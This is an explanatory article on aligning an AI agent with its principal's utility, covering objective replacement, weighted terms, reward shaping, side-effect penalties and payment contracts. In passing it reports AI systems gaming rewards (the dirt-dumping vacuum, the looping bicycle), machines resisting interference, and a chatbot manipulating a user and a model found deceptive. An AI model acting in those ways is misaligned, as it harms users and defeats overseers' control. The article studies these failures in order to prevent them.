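# Making an AI agent pursue its principal's utility instead of its own

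## What does it mean for an agent to pursue someone else's utility?

An artificial agent, such as a household robot or a program that books travel, chooses its actions according to an objective, which may not match the preferences of the person it works for. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, and part of it studies this mismatch mathematically, using tools from economics and decision theory (the formal study of choice). A designer can replace the agent's objective with the person's preferences, combine the two, or leave the objective alone and reward the agent for good results, and these approaches fail in different ways.

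### Agents, principals and utilities

In computer science, an *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and corporations. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, this sense of the word does not imply acting for somebody else. In economics, an agent is someone who takes on a task for a *principal*, as an employee does for an employer. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calls the AI system the agent and says the principal may be its user, its designer, the company behind it or a person affected by its decisions. Alignment research combines the two senses, so the agent is the artificial system that chooses actions and the principal is the person or group it acts for.

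A *utility function* ranks outcomes by giving each one a number. Suppose the principal's function, u_P, gives 10 to a morning with coffee, 6 to a morning with tea and 0 to a morning with neither. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual rule is to maximise expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. An errand that brings back coffee half the time and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 5, so she does better with an errand that is certain to bring back tea.

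Many artificial agents work from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of these rewards, often counting later rewards slightly less. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects a lot of reward. The reward function is easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

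An agent's *own* objective, u_A, is whatever its design or training makes it maximise. The term doesn't imply feelings or selfish drives. A chess program's objective is checkmate, though nobody thinks it feels a desire to win. Russell (2023) makes the same point to the US Senate in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, where he says that the trouble with capable machines is their competence and has little to do with sentience. When researchers write that a robot "wants" something, they mean that its objective assigns a higher number to outcomes in which that thing happens.

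An employee already has interests, and the employer has to work around them. A robot, on Russell's account, has none, and LaCroix likewise holds that the "values" of an artificial agent are programmed, not inherent. A designer who can choose u_A could therefore align the agent by setting u_A equal to u_P. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this premise but argue that the whole difficulty is one of information, because people can't write down the correct reward function. If they could, they could program it into a machine.

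### Copying, serving and obeying

*Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids the need to write a reward function by hand. It takes a record of someone's behaviour, assumes that she acted more or less optimally, and infers which reward function she was maximising. A tempting plan is to have a robot learn a person's reward function this way and then act on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out an obvious flaw in having a robot adopt the preferences it learns from people. A robot can learn from people's behaviour, particularly in the morning, that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" Let c_P be 1 if the principal drinks coffee and 0 if she does not, and let c_A be the same for the robot. Her utility is u_P = c_P. A robot that *copies* her preferences has u_A = c_A, which has the same form as her utility but depends on whether the robot drinks coffee. A robot that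 *serves* her preferences has u_A = c_P. If one cup is left in the pot, the copying robot drinks it and the serving robot brings it to her.

A machine can copy some of a person's goals without harming her, but not all of them. In a 2023 talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, Russell distinguished common goals from *indexical* ones, which are tied to the individual who holds them. If a person wants the climate to stop warming and a machine adopts that goal, either of them can achieve it and both objectives are satisfied. Drinking coffee and becoming ruler of the universe are indexical goals, because it matters who drinks the coffee or becomes ruler. A machine that copies an indexical goal wants the result for itself, which sets it against the person it learned from and harms her more as the machine becomes more capable.

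Serving a principal also differs from obeying her. An obedient agent carries out the content of an order, whereas a serving agent treats the order as evidence about what she prefers. Usually they do the same thing, because people mostly order what they want. But suppose she asks for coffee while the machine is full of descaling acid. An obedient agent that takes the order literally pours her a contaminated cup, while a serving agent infers that she had ordinary coffee in mind and doesn't pour. If she gives no order at all, the obedient agent has nothing to do, but the serving agent may still act, for example by putting the kettle on.

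In Russell's talk, commands, prohibitions and rewards all give the machine information about a person's utilities, and a machine that is unsure of those utilities will generally defer to what people tell it. This doesn't mean that serving the principal's utility is always safer than obeying her orders. An agent that is confident but mistaken about her utility may override a sensible order, which will look to her like disobedience. Serving and obeying also overlap, because some people value having the final say for its own sake, and for them a good deal of obedience is part of u_P.

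### Four objectives on paper

The formal options for an agent with a principal fit in one line each.

- Leave the agent as it is: maximise u_A.
- Add a term for the principal: maximise u_A + αu_P, where α is a positive weight.
- Keep u_A and pay the agent: maximise u_A + t(y), where t(y) is a payment, under a rule fixed in advance, for the observed result y.
- Serve a utility the agent does not know: maximise the expected value of u_P(θ), where θ stands for the unknown details of her preferences and the agent averages over its belief about θ.

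Leaving the agent alone works only where u_A happens to favour the same actions as u_P. With the added term, the agent trades its own objective against the principal's at a rate set by α. Economists' remedy is payment, which works only if something the principal can hand over already counts in the agent's objective. The payment must also depend on results that somebody can observe, and the principal's utility usually can't be observed. The last line, which omits u_A, underlies the *assistance game*, a two-player game in which both players share the human's reward, which only the human knows. If the agent's belief settles on a single value of θ, the line reduces to plain replacement, with a known u_P as the whole objective.

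The economic and AI cases also differ in what causes problems. LaCroix explains that in the idealised economic model, a principal who has the same information as her agent can write a contract that makes the agent act in her interest, even though its goals differ from hers. With an AI system, conflicting goals alone can cause a problem, because no one can specify the objective completely. LaCroix adds that even with a perfect objective, there would still be problems if nobody could check the system's outputs or if the objective belonged to the wrong people.

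### Russell's criticism of the "standard model"

Most AI work has used the approach at the top of that list, in which people write u_A. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, calls this the "standard model", in which people supply a machine's objectives and the machine works out how to achieve them. Under this model, a machine counts as intelligent insofar as its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Examples of such objectives are checkmate in chess and the destination in a navigation app. Control theorists who minimise a cost and statisticians who minimise a loss work in the same way.

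Russell objects that people outside the laboratory have very little chance of stating an objective completely and correctly. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains his view that they would have to list every goal, subgoal, exception and caveat and give each the right weight, when they do not even know what all of these are. He adds that a capable machine with a faulty objective will take steps to make sure of achieving it, including acquiring resources and resisting interference, so the errors remain while the machine becomes more powerful. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too.

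A present-day example is the recommender system that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is clicks or something close to them, and Russell argues that such systems learn to change their users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the example's fame suggests. In his Senate testimony, Russell bases the claim on theoretical analysis and simulations, and blames the companies' secrecy for the lack of large experiments.

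Russell proposes correcting the definition to say that machines should act to achieve *our* objectives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for doing this. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The essay points out that uncertainty about preferences would not by itself change what a robot does. Suppose a robot gives a 60% chance to "she wants coffee" and 40% to "she wants tea", where the right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. If the robot can never learn more, it brings coffee, for an expected 6. A robot with a fixed objective of 6 for coffee and 4 for tea would also bring coffee. Now suppose the robot can ask her, which bothers her enough to subtract 1. The uncertain robot asks, because it then expects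 9 instead of 6. The robot with the fixed objective doesn't ask, because the answer wouldn't change its choice and asking would still subtract 1. Russell's model differs from the standard one because the machine can get information about preferences while it is running.

The new machine also has a fixed objective, as a critic could point out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the robot always has the fixed objective of optimising reward for the human, while its knowledge of that reward changes. But the complaint against the standard model is that designers have to write down the contents of the objective in advance. Part of that problem remains, because a designer still has to specify or train how the machine infers preferences from behaviour. If that inference is wrong, the machine will serve preferences that nobody has.

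Russell returned to the subject in October 2026, in an interview with the technology news site The Information. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of his argument. Russell first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regrets it. The word has led people to think that the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which Russell considers unattainable. It has also led them to picture alignment as a job that someone finishes once before leaving the system to run. Literal commands worked in the laboratory,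 where a user could safely tell a robot to go to the lift because it could only drive around the building, but they stop working when the machine can do far more than its user can foresee.

In the 2023 talk, Russell had already called it a mistake to expect that people could align the machine and then let it go, so this is neither the despair nor the change of mind that the headlines suggest. He gave two reasons: in whole areas of life there is no human behaviour to learn from, and people don't know their own preferences in those areas either. Assistance games are meant for machines that never finish learning. If perfect alignment were attainable, the standard model would be adequate, because the designer could just write down u_P.

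### The written objective and the trained one

In all four lines of notation, we assume that somebody knows u_A. The designer of a chess program knows it because they wrote it. But a large language model gets its behaviour from training, and the objective its designer writes down (such as predicting the next word or scoring well with human raters) may not be the one the finished system acts on.

Russell suggests that an AI's goals might come to differ from its principal's through imitation. Language models learn to reproduce human text, which people write for purposes such as persuading a reader, selling something or winning someone's affection. A model that imitates the words well may also acquire the purposes, as separate modes that a conversation can switch on. Russell's example, in the July 2023 testimony, is the conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, kept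 telling the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. One transcript is weak evidence, since a system with no goal could produce the same text by continuing a familiar kind of story. But if Russell is right, training on human text would recreate the problem of the coffee robot by copying people's indexical goals without anyone having decided to. In December, Russell told senators that "we don't even know what their objectives are".

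In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments by other writers that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Their conclusion is compatible with much of Russell's complaint, because a system that doesn't threaten humanity's survival can still pursue goals that are no use to its principal.

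No one can directly replace u_A with u_P in an agent of this sort. The designer can choose a training target and then has to find out what the training produced. Opinions on the results so far differ. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), first written for readers inside the AI company Anthropic, was fairly hopeful. It rated most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" and expected the serious difficulty to come with later ones.

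## How does replacing an objective differ from adding a term to it?

Suppose a travel agency's booking program is designed to maximise commission, and the traveller is its principal. For one trip, it can book any of three flights. Flight X pays a commission of 10 but leaves at five in the morning and is worth only 2 to the traveller. Flight Y pays 4 and is worth 6 to her, and flight Z pays nothing and is worth 9. With its own objective u_A, the program books X. If the designer replaces u_A with the traveller's utility u_P, the program books Z.

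If the designer instead adds a term, the program maximises u_A + αu_P, and the booking depends on the weight α. X scores 10 + 2α, Y scores 4 + 6α and Z scores 9α, so Z beats X only when α exceeds 10/7, or about 1.43. At a weight of 1.4, the program counts a point of the traveller's value for more than a point of commission, but it still books her the same dawn flight as it would with no added term.

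Flight Y, the compromise, never scores highest, whatever the weight. A program that booked X 40% of the time and Z 60% of the time would earn the same average commission as Y and give the traveller an average of 6.2 instead of 6. An option that a mixture of others beats in this way can't have the highest weighted sum, so as α rises, the program switches from the traveller's worst flight to her best without ever choosing Y.

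Now add option W, a package that pays a commission of 100 and is worth nothing to the traveller.

| Option | Commission | Value to traveller | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 | Score at α = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 34 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 76 |
| Z | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 108 |
| W | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before W was added to the menu, a weight of α = 2 was enough to make the agent book Z. With W on the menu, α has to exceed 100/9, or about 11.1. An agent whose objective is replaced with the traveller's utility books Z from both menus, and from any other menu where Z is best for the traveller, because its new objective gives commission no weight.

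The program gives up the traveller's best flight when another option's extra commission, divided by the traveller's loss, exceeds α. Whatever finite α the designer picks, an option that pays 9α + 1 and is worth nothing to the traveller beats Z. If the set of options is fixed and finite, the designer can prevent this by calculating the largest such ratio and setting α above it. But a program that can negotiate with airlines or put together its own packages can create new options. The more options it can find, the more likely it is that one has a ratio above α, so a weight that passed every test on last year's flights may be too low for this year's.

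### A weight needs a common scale

The threshold of 1.43 also depends on the units. If the agency records commission in cents instead of dollars, flight X pays 1,000 and the threshold rises to about 143, although nobody's preferences have changed. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, so u_A and u_P alone don't determine how to weigh one against the other. Replacement avoids this problem because multiplying u_P by 100 doesn't change which option ranks highest.

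Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, deal with scale by taking logarithms of all payoffs before adding them. Multiplying a payoff by 100 then only adds a constant to its logarithm, which changes no choices. In the flight example, the program would maximise log u_A + α log u_P. Between X and Y, it books Y once α exceeds 0.83, a compromise it could never reach by maximising the plain sum. But it never books Z, because Z pays no commission and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues assume that every payoff is positive. Under that assumption, the program's choice no longer depends on the unit of each payoff, but it does depend on where zero is set, since adding 10 to every commission would make Z a possible choice again.

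### The selfishness level of a game

The flight program chooses alone, but when several agents choose at once, each one's best action depends on what the others do, so the threshold weight is a property of the whole game. A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own action. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) call the sum of all players' payoffs the social welfare, and an outcome with the highest sum a social optimum. They make the players partly altruistic by adding α × (social welfare) to each player's payoff. The *selfishness level* of the game is the smallest α at which some social optimum is a Nash equilibrium.

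Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1 and cuts the total from 4 to 3, so the altruistic term offsets this gain when α is at least 1, and the selfishness level is 1. Apt and Schäfer call a player's own gain divided by the loss in welfare the *appeal factor* of a deviation. It is similar to the ratio of extra commission to lost value in the flight example.

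The same ratio gives the selfishness level for n players. Suppose each cooperator gives up c to provide a benefit b to every other player. A player who defects saves c while the group loses b(n − 1) − c, so the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). It falls as the group grows, because each act of cooperation helps more people. In a public goods game, the level rises with group size instead. Players contribute to a pot, which a central authority multiplies by m and splits equally. A player who holds back one unit gains 1 − m/n while the group loses m − 1, so the level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), or zero once m reaches n. With a multiplier of 2, the level is 0.5 for four players and 0.98 for a hundred, because each contributor gets back less of what they put in as the group grows.

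Some games have no finite level. In matching pennies, one player wins a coin from the other if two pennies match and loses one if they don't. Total welfare is zero in every outcome, so the altruistic term is also zero, and adding it leaves the game unchanged for any α. Apt and Schäfer also get an infinite level for Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much of the same product to make and welfare is their joint profit. Joint profit is flat at its maximum, so a firm that produces slightly more than the output that achieves it barely reduces joint profit but noticeably raises its own. The appeal factor grows without limit as the deviation shrinks.

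Apt and Schäfer take an infinite level to mean that altruism of this kind cannot produce cooperation. That is right for matching pennies but too harsh for Cournot competition. Suppose two firms earn a joint profit of S(12 − S) at total output S. Their joint profit peaks at 36, when output is 6, but with no altruism they produce 8 and earn 32. With an altruism weight of α = 1 they earn 35.3, and with α = 10 they earn 35.98. No finite weight makes them fully cooperative, but a moderate one recovers nearly all of the loss. An agent with an added term can behave the same way when it chooses from a continuous range instead of a few options. It always adjusts its choice slightly in its own favour, though the principal may hardly notice.

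A finite level doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because the definition requires only one equilibrium to be optimal. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each prefers to hunt hare if the other does. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so the level is zero. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, and two agents that start out hunting hare can keep doing so.

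Social welfare also differs from a principal's utility because it includes the agent's own payoff. Adding commission and traveller's value gives 12 for X, 10 for Y and 9 for Z, so a program that served total welfare would book the dawn flight. Apt and Schäfer show that their version of altruism gives the same results as one in which each player puts weight 1 − δ on their own payoff and δ on everyone else's, where δ = α/(1 + 2α). The prisoner's dilemma's altruism level of 1 becomes δ = 1/3. However large α gets, δ stays below a half, so players always give their own payoff more weight than anyone else's. Replacement corresponds to δ = 1. Whether the agency's commission should count at all depends on whom the program works for, and a designer who adds "social welfare" to an objective has decided, perhaps without noticing, that it does.

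### Added terms that change nothing

In reinforcement learning, an added term can leave the best policy unchanged whatever its weight. When a task gives reward only rarely, such as at the exit of a maze, designers often add a bonus for the agent to learn from along the way. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can backfire. In a well-known example from the 1990s, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in loops, collecting the bonus again each time.

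Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Assign each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be higher nearer the goal. Let γ be the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. For moving from s to s′, pay the agent

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof that this is harmless takes one line. Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

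[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every term between the first and the last, such as γΦ(s₁), appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever the task ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. Every policy's score therefore shifts by the same constant, and the policies' ranking doesn't change. In a task that never ends, the result is the same if the potentials are bounded, because γ^T shrinks the last term towards zero.

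Suppose γ = 0.9, the start has potential 2, and the agent can reach the end through a situation with potential 5 or one with potential 1. On the first route, the added term is 2.5 and then −5, which discounts to −4.5, for a total of −2. On the second route, it is −1.1 and then −1, which discounts to −0.9, for the same total.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended this by characterising all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

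A designer who wants an agent to serve someone could add a term that has no effect. Suppose the flight program gets a potential-based bonus at each step for any rise in the traveller's satisfaction with her itinerary. If the potential goes to zero when the booking closes, the bonuses cancel and the program books X. If the potential keeps the value of the booked flight, the bonuses total γ^T u_P minus a constant, which is the ordinary added term with a slight discount for delay. The two designs can give identical bonuses at every step but the last, so no one could tell them apart by watching the program's rewards during a search.

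A term that doesn't change the best policy can still change what an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning methods, potential-based bonuses have the same effect on the updates as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Depending on how good the potential is, it therefore gives the learner a head start or initially misdirects it.

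In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured the difference in 160 training runs on small grid worlds, where an agent with a limited view had to find the one gap in a wall or in a line of lava. In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path to the goal sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. This could happen because stepping into lava ends the task, where the potential is zero. Halfway along the route, the fatal step therefore gives a bonus of about 0.5, while the best safe step gives about 0.12. The bonuses still cancel over the whole episode, and dying is never the best policy, but a learner still acting almost at random encounters the large bonus first.

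Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewards every step closer to the goal and doesn't penalize steps away, as in the bicycle case. Under this bonus, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1. No agent learned the task in 20 runs with this bonus.

These guarantees apply only to adding a term. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) separates methods that add to a task's reward from methods that substitute another reward for it, and notes that "preserving the original task" has no meaning for substitutes unless someone proves a specific link between the two rewards. One of his examples of substitution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on a learned score of what people prefer, when they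 keep retraining that score during the process. There is no separate task reward in this case, so any error in the learned score is an equal error in the agent's objective.

### Penalties for side effects

In the flight example, u_A was the agency's interest and competed with the traveller's. Research on side effects starts instead with a reward r for a task that the principal set herself, but r omits something she cares about. For example, she asks a robot to carry a box across the room and doesn't mention the vase in its path. The usual remedy is to give the agent r − βd, where d measures how far it has changed its surroundings from some baseline and β sets the size of the penalty. The added term stands in for the part of u_P that she left out.

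Here a very large weight is no safer than a small one, because if β is too high, the best policy is to leave the box where it is. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task. The penalty d describes what the principal wants too poorly to replace r, so it works only when added to r.

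Choosing d is harder than choosing the weight. One simple measure penalises the agent for doing anything it can't undo. But an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and once it has, it gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues instead reward the agent for still being able to carry out possible later tasks in the same place. A robot that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it afterwards, so it loses some of this reward, and it loses more if it ruins more later tasks.

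This term created a new problem. If a person is eating, the agent can keep later tasks involving the food possible by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive, and they saw the behaviour in a grid world. Their correction compares the agent with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and gives it no credit for keeping a task possible that would have become impossible under that policy. They proved that this removes the incentive in environments without randomness.

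The correction requires the designer to define "doing nothing" and choose when the comparison starts. An agent might open the front door to go to the shop, letting in a draught that will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the designer compares each step with doing nothing from the step before, the broken vase counts as the default once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to shut it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had followed the baseline from the beginning.

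### Terms for other people's future

A side effect matters because of the people it affects, and some of them may like it. For this reason, *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) drops the measure of disturbance and adds other people's expected future value directly. In the basic version, the agent gets its own reward while it works and, when it finishes, an extra reward based on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind. "Caring coefficients" set the weight on each party, and the agent averages over its uncertainty about the others' values.

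In one of their experiments, two agents need the same key to get into a factory and make a box. Each step loses a point. With no weight on the second agent, the first keeps the key and finishes with −24, which leaves the second with −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent starts returning it at a weight of 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, which lowers its own score by 8 points and raises the other's by 8. Both thresholds are the agent's own loss divided by the other's gain, as with the flights. The second switch leaves the combined score unchanged at −58.

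Giving one party a heavy weight can harm a third. In another grid, three agents are heading for an exit, and the short route crosses a garden that belongs to one of them. The owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The acting agent goes around the garden when the owner's weight is 1, but when the weight is 10 it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way as well. A designer could prevent this with a different term. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe versions that protect whoever ends up worst off, or that count only harm and give no credit for help.

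They also point out a flaw in the basic version. The extra amount is added only when the agent finishes, so an agent whose work leaves people worse off can avoid the penalty by never finishing. For example, a flight program with only bad flights to offer might keep searching forever. They prove that this can't happen if rewards are undiscounted, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is sure to finish. Designers can check the first two conditions fairly easily.

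The agent also needs an estimate of u_P to put in the term, which is a harder requirement. In simulations, researchers often give each agent the others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) objects that nobody can see another person's reward in real life, and trains agents without it. Each agent learned a model of its own reward, applied that model to what it saw others do, and used the result in its social term. In three games that test volunteering, contributing to a public good and sparing a shared resource, the best such agents earned more as a group than agents with no social term. In two of the games, they matched agents that could see the true rewards.

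In the main experiments, every agent's reward came from the same function, so an agent could roughly estimate another's reward by working out what it would have earned in the other's place. But a machine and a person don't share a reward function. A flight program that judged bookings this way would count the commission on flight X as a benefit to the traveller, much as the coffee robot took a person's liking for coffee as a reason to drink it.

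### Rewards that are almost the same

With full replacement, agent and principal have identical rewards, and any change that raises the agent's expected total raises hers equally. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, work out how much of this survives when the rewards are only close. In their model an agent decides at each step whether to act alone or to ask, while a human decides whether to trust it or to oversee it. Each player's reward is a common reward plus a private part, which is never larger than κ in either direction. If the agent gains by acting alone at some point where it used to ask, the human's expected total can fall by at most

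4κ/(1 − γ).

This comes from the difference between the two players' rewards, which is at most 2κ on any step. With discount factor γ, their totals over an infinite future differ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). The change can move that difference from one extreme to the opposite one, a shift of up to 4κ/(1 − γ).

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 4, which is large for rewards that agree to within a couple of hundredths at every step. In the worst case, the change moves the agent's private part from −0.01 to +0.01 on every future step. This is worth 2 in total, so the agent will accept a loss of up to 2 in the common reward to get it. If the human's private part moves the opposite way, she loses another 2. The common loss could come all at once, as a single serious harm that the agent accepts in exchange for small gains spread over many steps. At γ = 0.999 the bound rises to 40, so the rewards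 must match more closely when the agent is more patient.

However, the losses don't accumulate, because the argument compares only two policies and doesn't depend on the change between them being small. If an agent makes a thousand changes and each raises its own expected total, the last policy is still better for it than the first, so the human is at most 4 worse off than at the start.

The result applies to added terms because dividing an objective by a positive number doesn't change which choices maximise it. Maximising u_A + αu_P is therefore the same as maximising u_P + u_A/α, the principal's utility plus a private term. If u_A stays between −1 and 1 on each step, a weight of α = 100 keeps the private term between −0.01 and 0.01. The principal has no private term of her own in this case, so the bound is half as large and she can lose at most 2.

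### Reasons to keep the agent's own term

Package W harmed the traveller because nothing limited the commission. If a law capped commissions at 10, the traveller could lose at most 10/α on any single booking compared with her best flight, because the program never gives up more than 1 point of her value for each α points of commission. A weight of 10 would limit the loss to 1 point, even if nobody knew in advance which options would be on the menu. So where an agent's own gains are bounded and the designer knows the bound, an added term can come as close to replacement as the principal needs. Paying an agent for results also adds a term. A designer who can't find a bound could rank the principal's utility strictly above u_A, using u_A only to break ties, but then there is no weight to adjust.

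Keeping u_A can be useful. If two flights are both worth 9 to the traveller and one of them pays a commission, the program with an added term books that one, and the agency earns something without making her worse off. A program with a replaced objective would rank the two equally. It would also book a flight worth 9.01 to the traveller over one worth 9 even if that cost the agency ten thousand dollars, unless the traveller herself minded. Most principals' choices affect other people, and u_A may be the only part of the objective that counts their losses.

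Keeping the agent's own term can also prevent a bad choice when its estimate of u_P is wrong. Suppose the program estimates that flight V, on an airline close to bankruptcy, is worth 12 to the traveller, when it is really worth 1. Booking V also costs the agency 8 in guarantees. With replacement, the program books V. With an added term, V scores −8 + 12α and Z scores 9α, so the program books Z over V as long as α is below 8/3. The weight must therefore be between 1.43 and 2.67, high enough to outweigh the commission on X but low enough for the cost of V to rule it out. If W is also on the menu, the weight must exceed 11.1, so no value of α gets the traveller her best flight.

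This protection also depends on the agency losing money on the flight that the program has misjudged. If the failing airline offered a commission of 8 to attract bookings, V would beat Z at every weight. The program would book V even with α at 1, where it would have booked X if V were not available. An added u_A is a good safeguard only if it is low where the estimate of u_P is likely to be too high. Commission has no particular tendency to be low there, so a designer who wants this safeguard has to choose u_A for that purpose, for example by making it a penalty on bookings unlike those travellers have been happy with before.

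## Can payments align an agent that keeps its own objective?

Replacing an agent's objective or adding a term to it requires access to that objective. Employers lack this access to their employees' objectives, as do customers to those of software agents that other companies run. A principal without access can still pay the agent when things go well for her, which gives it a reason to help. Economists have worked out what such payments cost the principal and when they fail.

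*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines *agency costs* as the sum of three costs that arise when a principal relies on an agent that won't always act in her best interests. The principal can pay to monitor the agent, and the agent can pay for guarantees of its own good behaviour (*bonding*). The agent's decisions usually still cost the principal something, and this is the *residual loss*.

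### A bonus for work that nobody sees

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) formalises the problem. An agent chooses an action in private, and the action and luck together produce a result x. The principal sees x but not the action, so she can't pay for the action directly. Economists call this *hidden action*, and the resulting problem *moral hazard*. The principal chooses a payment rule s(x) to maximise her expected utility from what is left, x − s(x), under two conditions. The *participation constraint* requires that the agent expect at least as much utility from taking the job as from turning it down. The *incentive constraint* requires that the action she intends be the one the agent likes best under the payment rule.

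Suppose the owner of a shop uses another company's software agent to look for a cheaper supplier. A thorough search costs the agent 2 in computing time and succeeds with probability 0.9. A cursory search costs it nothing and succeeds with probability 0.4. Success is worth 10 to the owner, so a thorough search is worth 5 more to her on average than a cursory one. But she can't tell from the result which search the agent ran, because either can succeed or fail. Without a bonus, the agent runs the cursory search, which is worth 4 to her on average.

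If the owner pays a bonus b for success, the agent expects 0.9b − 2 from a thorough search and 0.4b from a cursory one. It prefers the thorough search when 0.5b is at least 2, so the smallest bonus that works is 4, assuming the agent breaks ties in her favour. The owner then expects 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4. The agent expects 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, which is more than it needs to take the job if its alternative is worth nothing. Economists call this surplus a *rent*.

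The agent gets a rent because of *limited liability*, the assumption that payments can't be negative. If the owner could fine the agent, she could pay 2.4 for success and charge 1.6 for failure. The difference is still 4, so the agent still searches thoroughly, but its expected pay is now 2, which just covers its costs. The owner gets the whole surplus of 7. Because of payment rules like this one, a principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent that is indifferent to risk, as Harris and Raviv (1979) showed. But the fine works only if the agent has something the owner can take.

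The rent can also prevent useful work. If a cheaper supplier is worth only 6 to the owner, a thorough search still adds 3 in value for a cost of 2. But the owner nets 0.9 × (6 − 4) = 1.8 if she pays the bonus and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 if she doesn't, so she settles for the cursory search.

In Holmstrom's own model, the loss comes instead from the agent's dislike of risk. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines a machine's expected running time. If the owner could see the effort, she would pay a fixed wage of 1/4 and the machine would run for 1 unit of time on average. When she sees only the running time x, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)². The repairman's pay now depends partly on luck. Inducing more effort would make his pay riskier still, so the owner accepts less effort, and the expected running time falls to 1/2.

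Holmstrom also proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In the shop example, the owner also gains from such information, but because of limited liability. Suppose she gets a log that is right 80% of the time about which search the agent ran. She pays only if the search succeeds and the log shows a thorough one, which happens with probability 0.72 after a thorough search and 0.08 after a cursory one. The smallest bonus that makes a thorough search worthwhile for the agent is now 3.125. The owner nets 6.75, and the agent's rent falls from 1.6 to 0.25.

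Payments are unnecessary if the agent shares the owner's utility. An agent whose objective is the owner's gain minus the computing bill runs the thorough search unpaid, and she keeps the full surplus of 7. Adding her gain to the agent's own objective with a weight of 0.4 also works, because thoroughness is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the agent, just enough to cover its cost. A bonus of 4 out of 10 would lead the agent to make the same choice, but it costs the owner 3.6 on average, while a designer can add the weight for free.

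### Contracts with gaps

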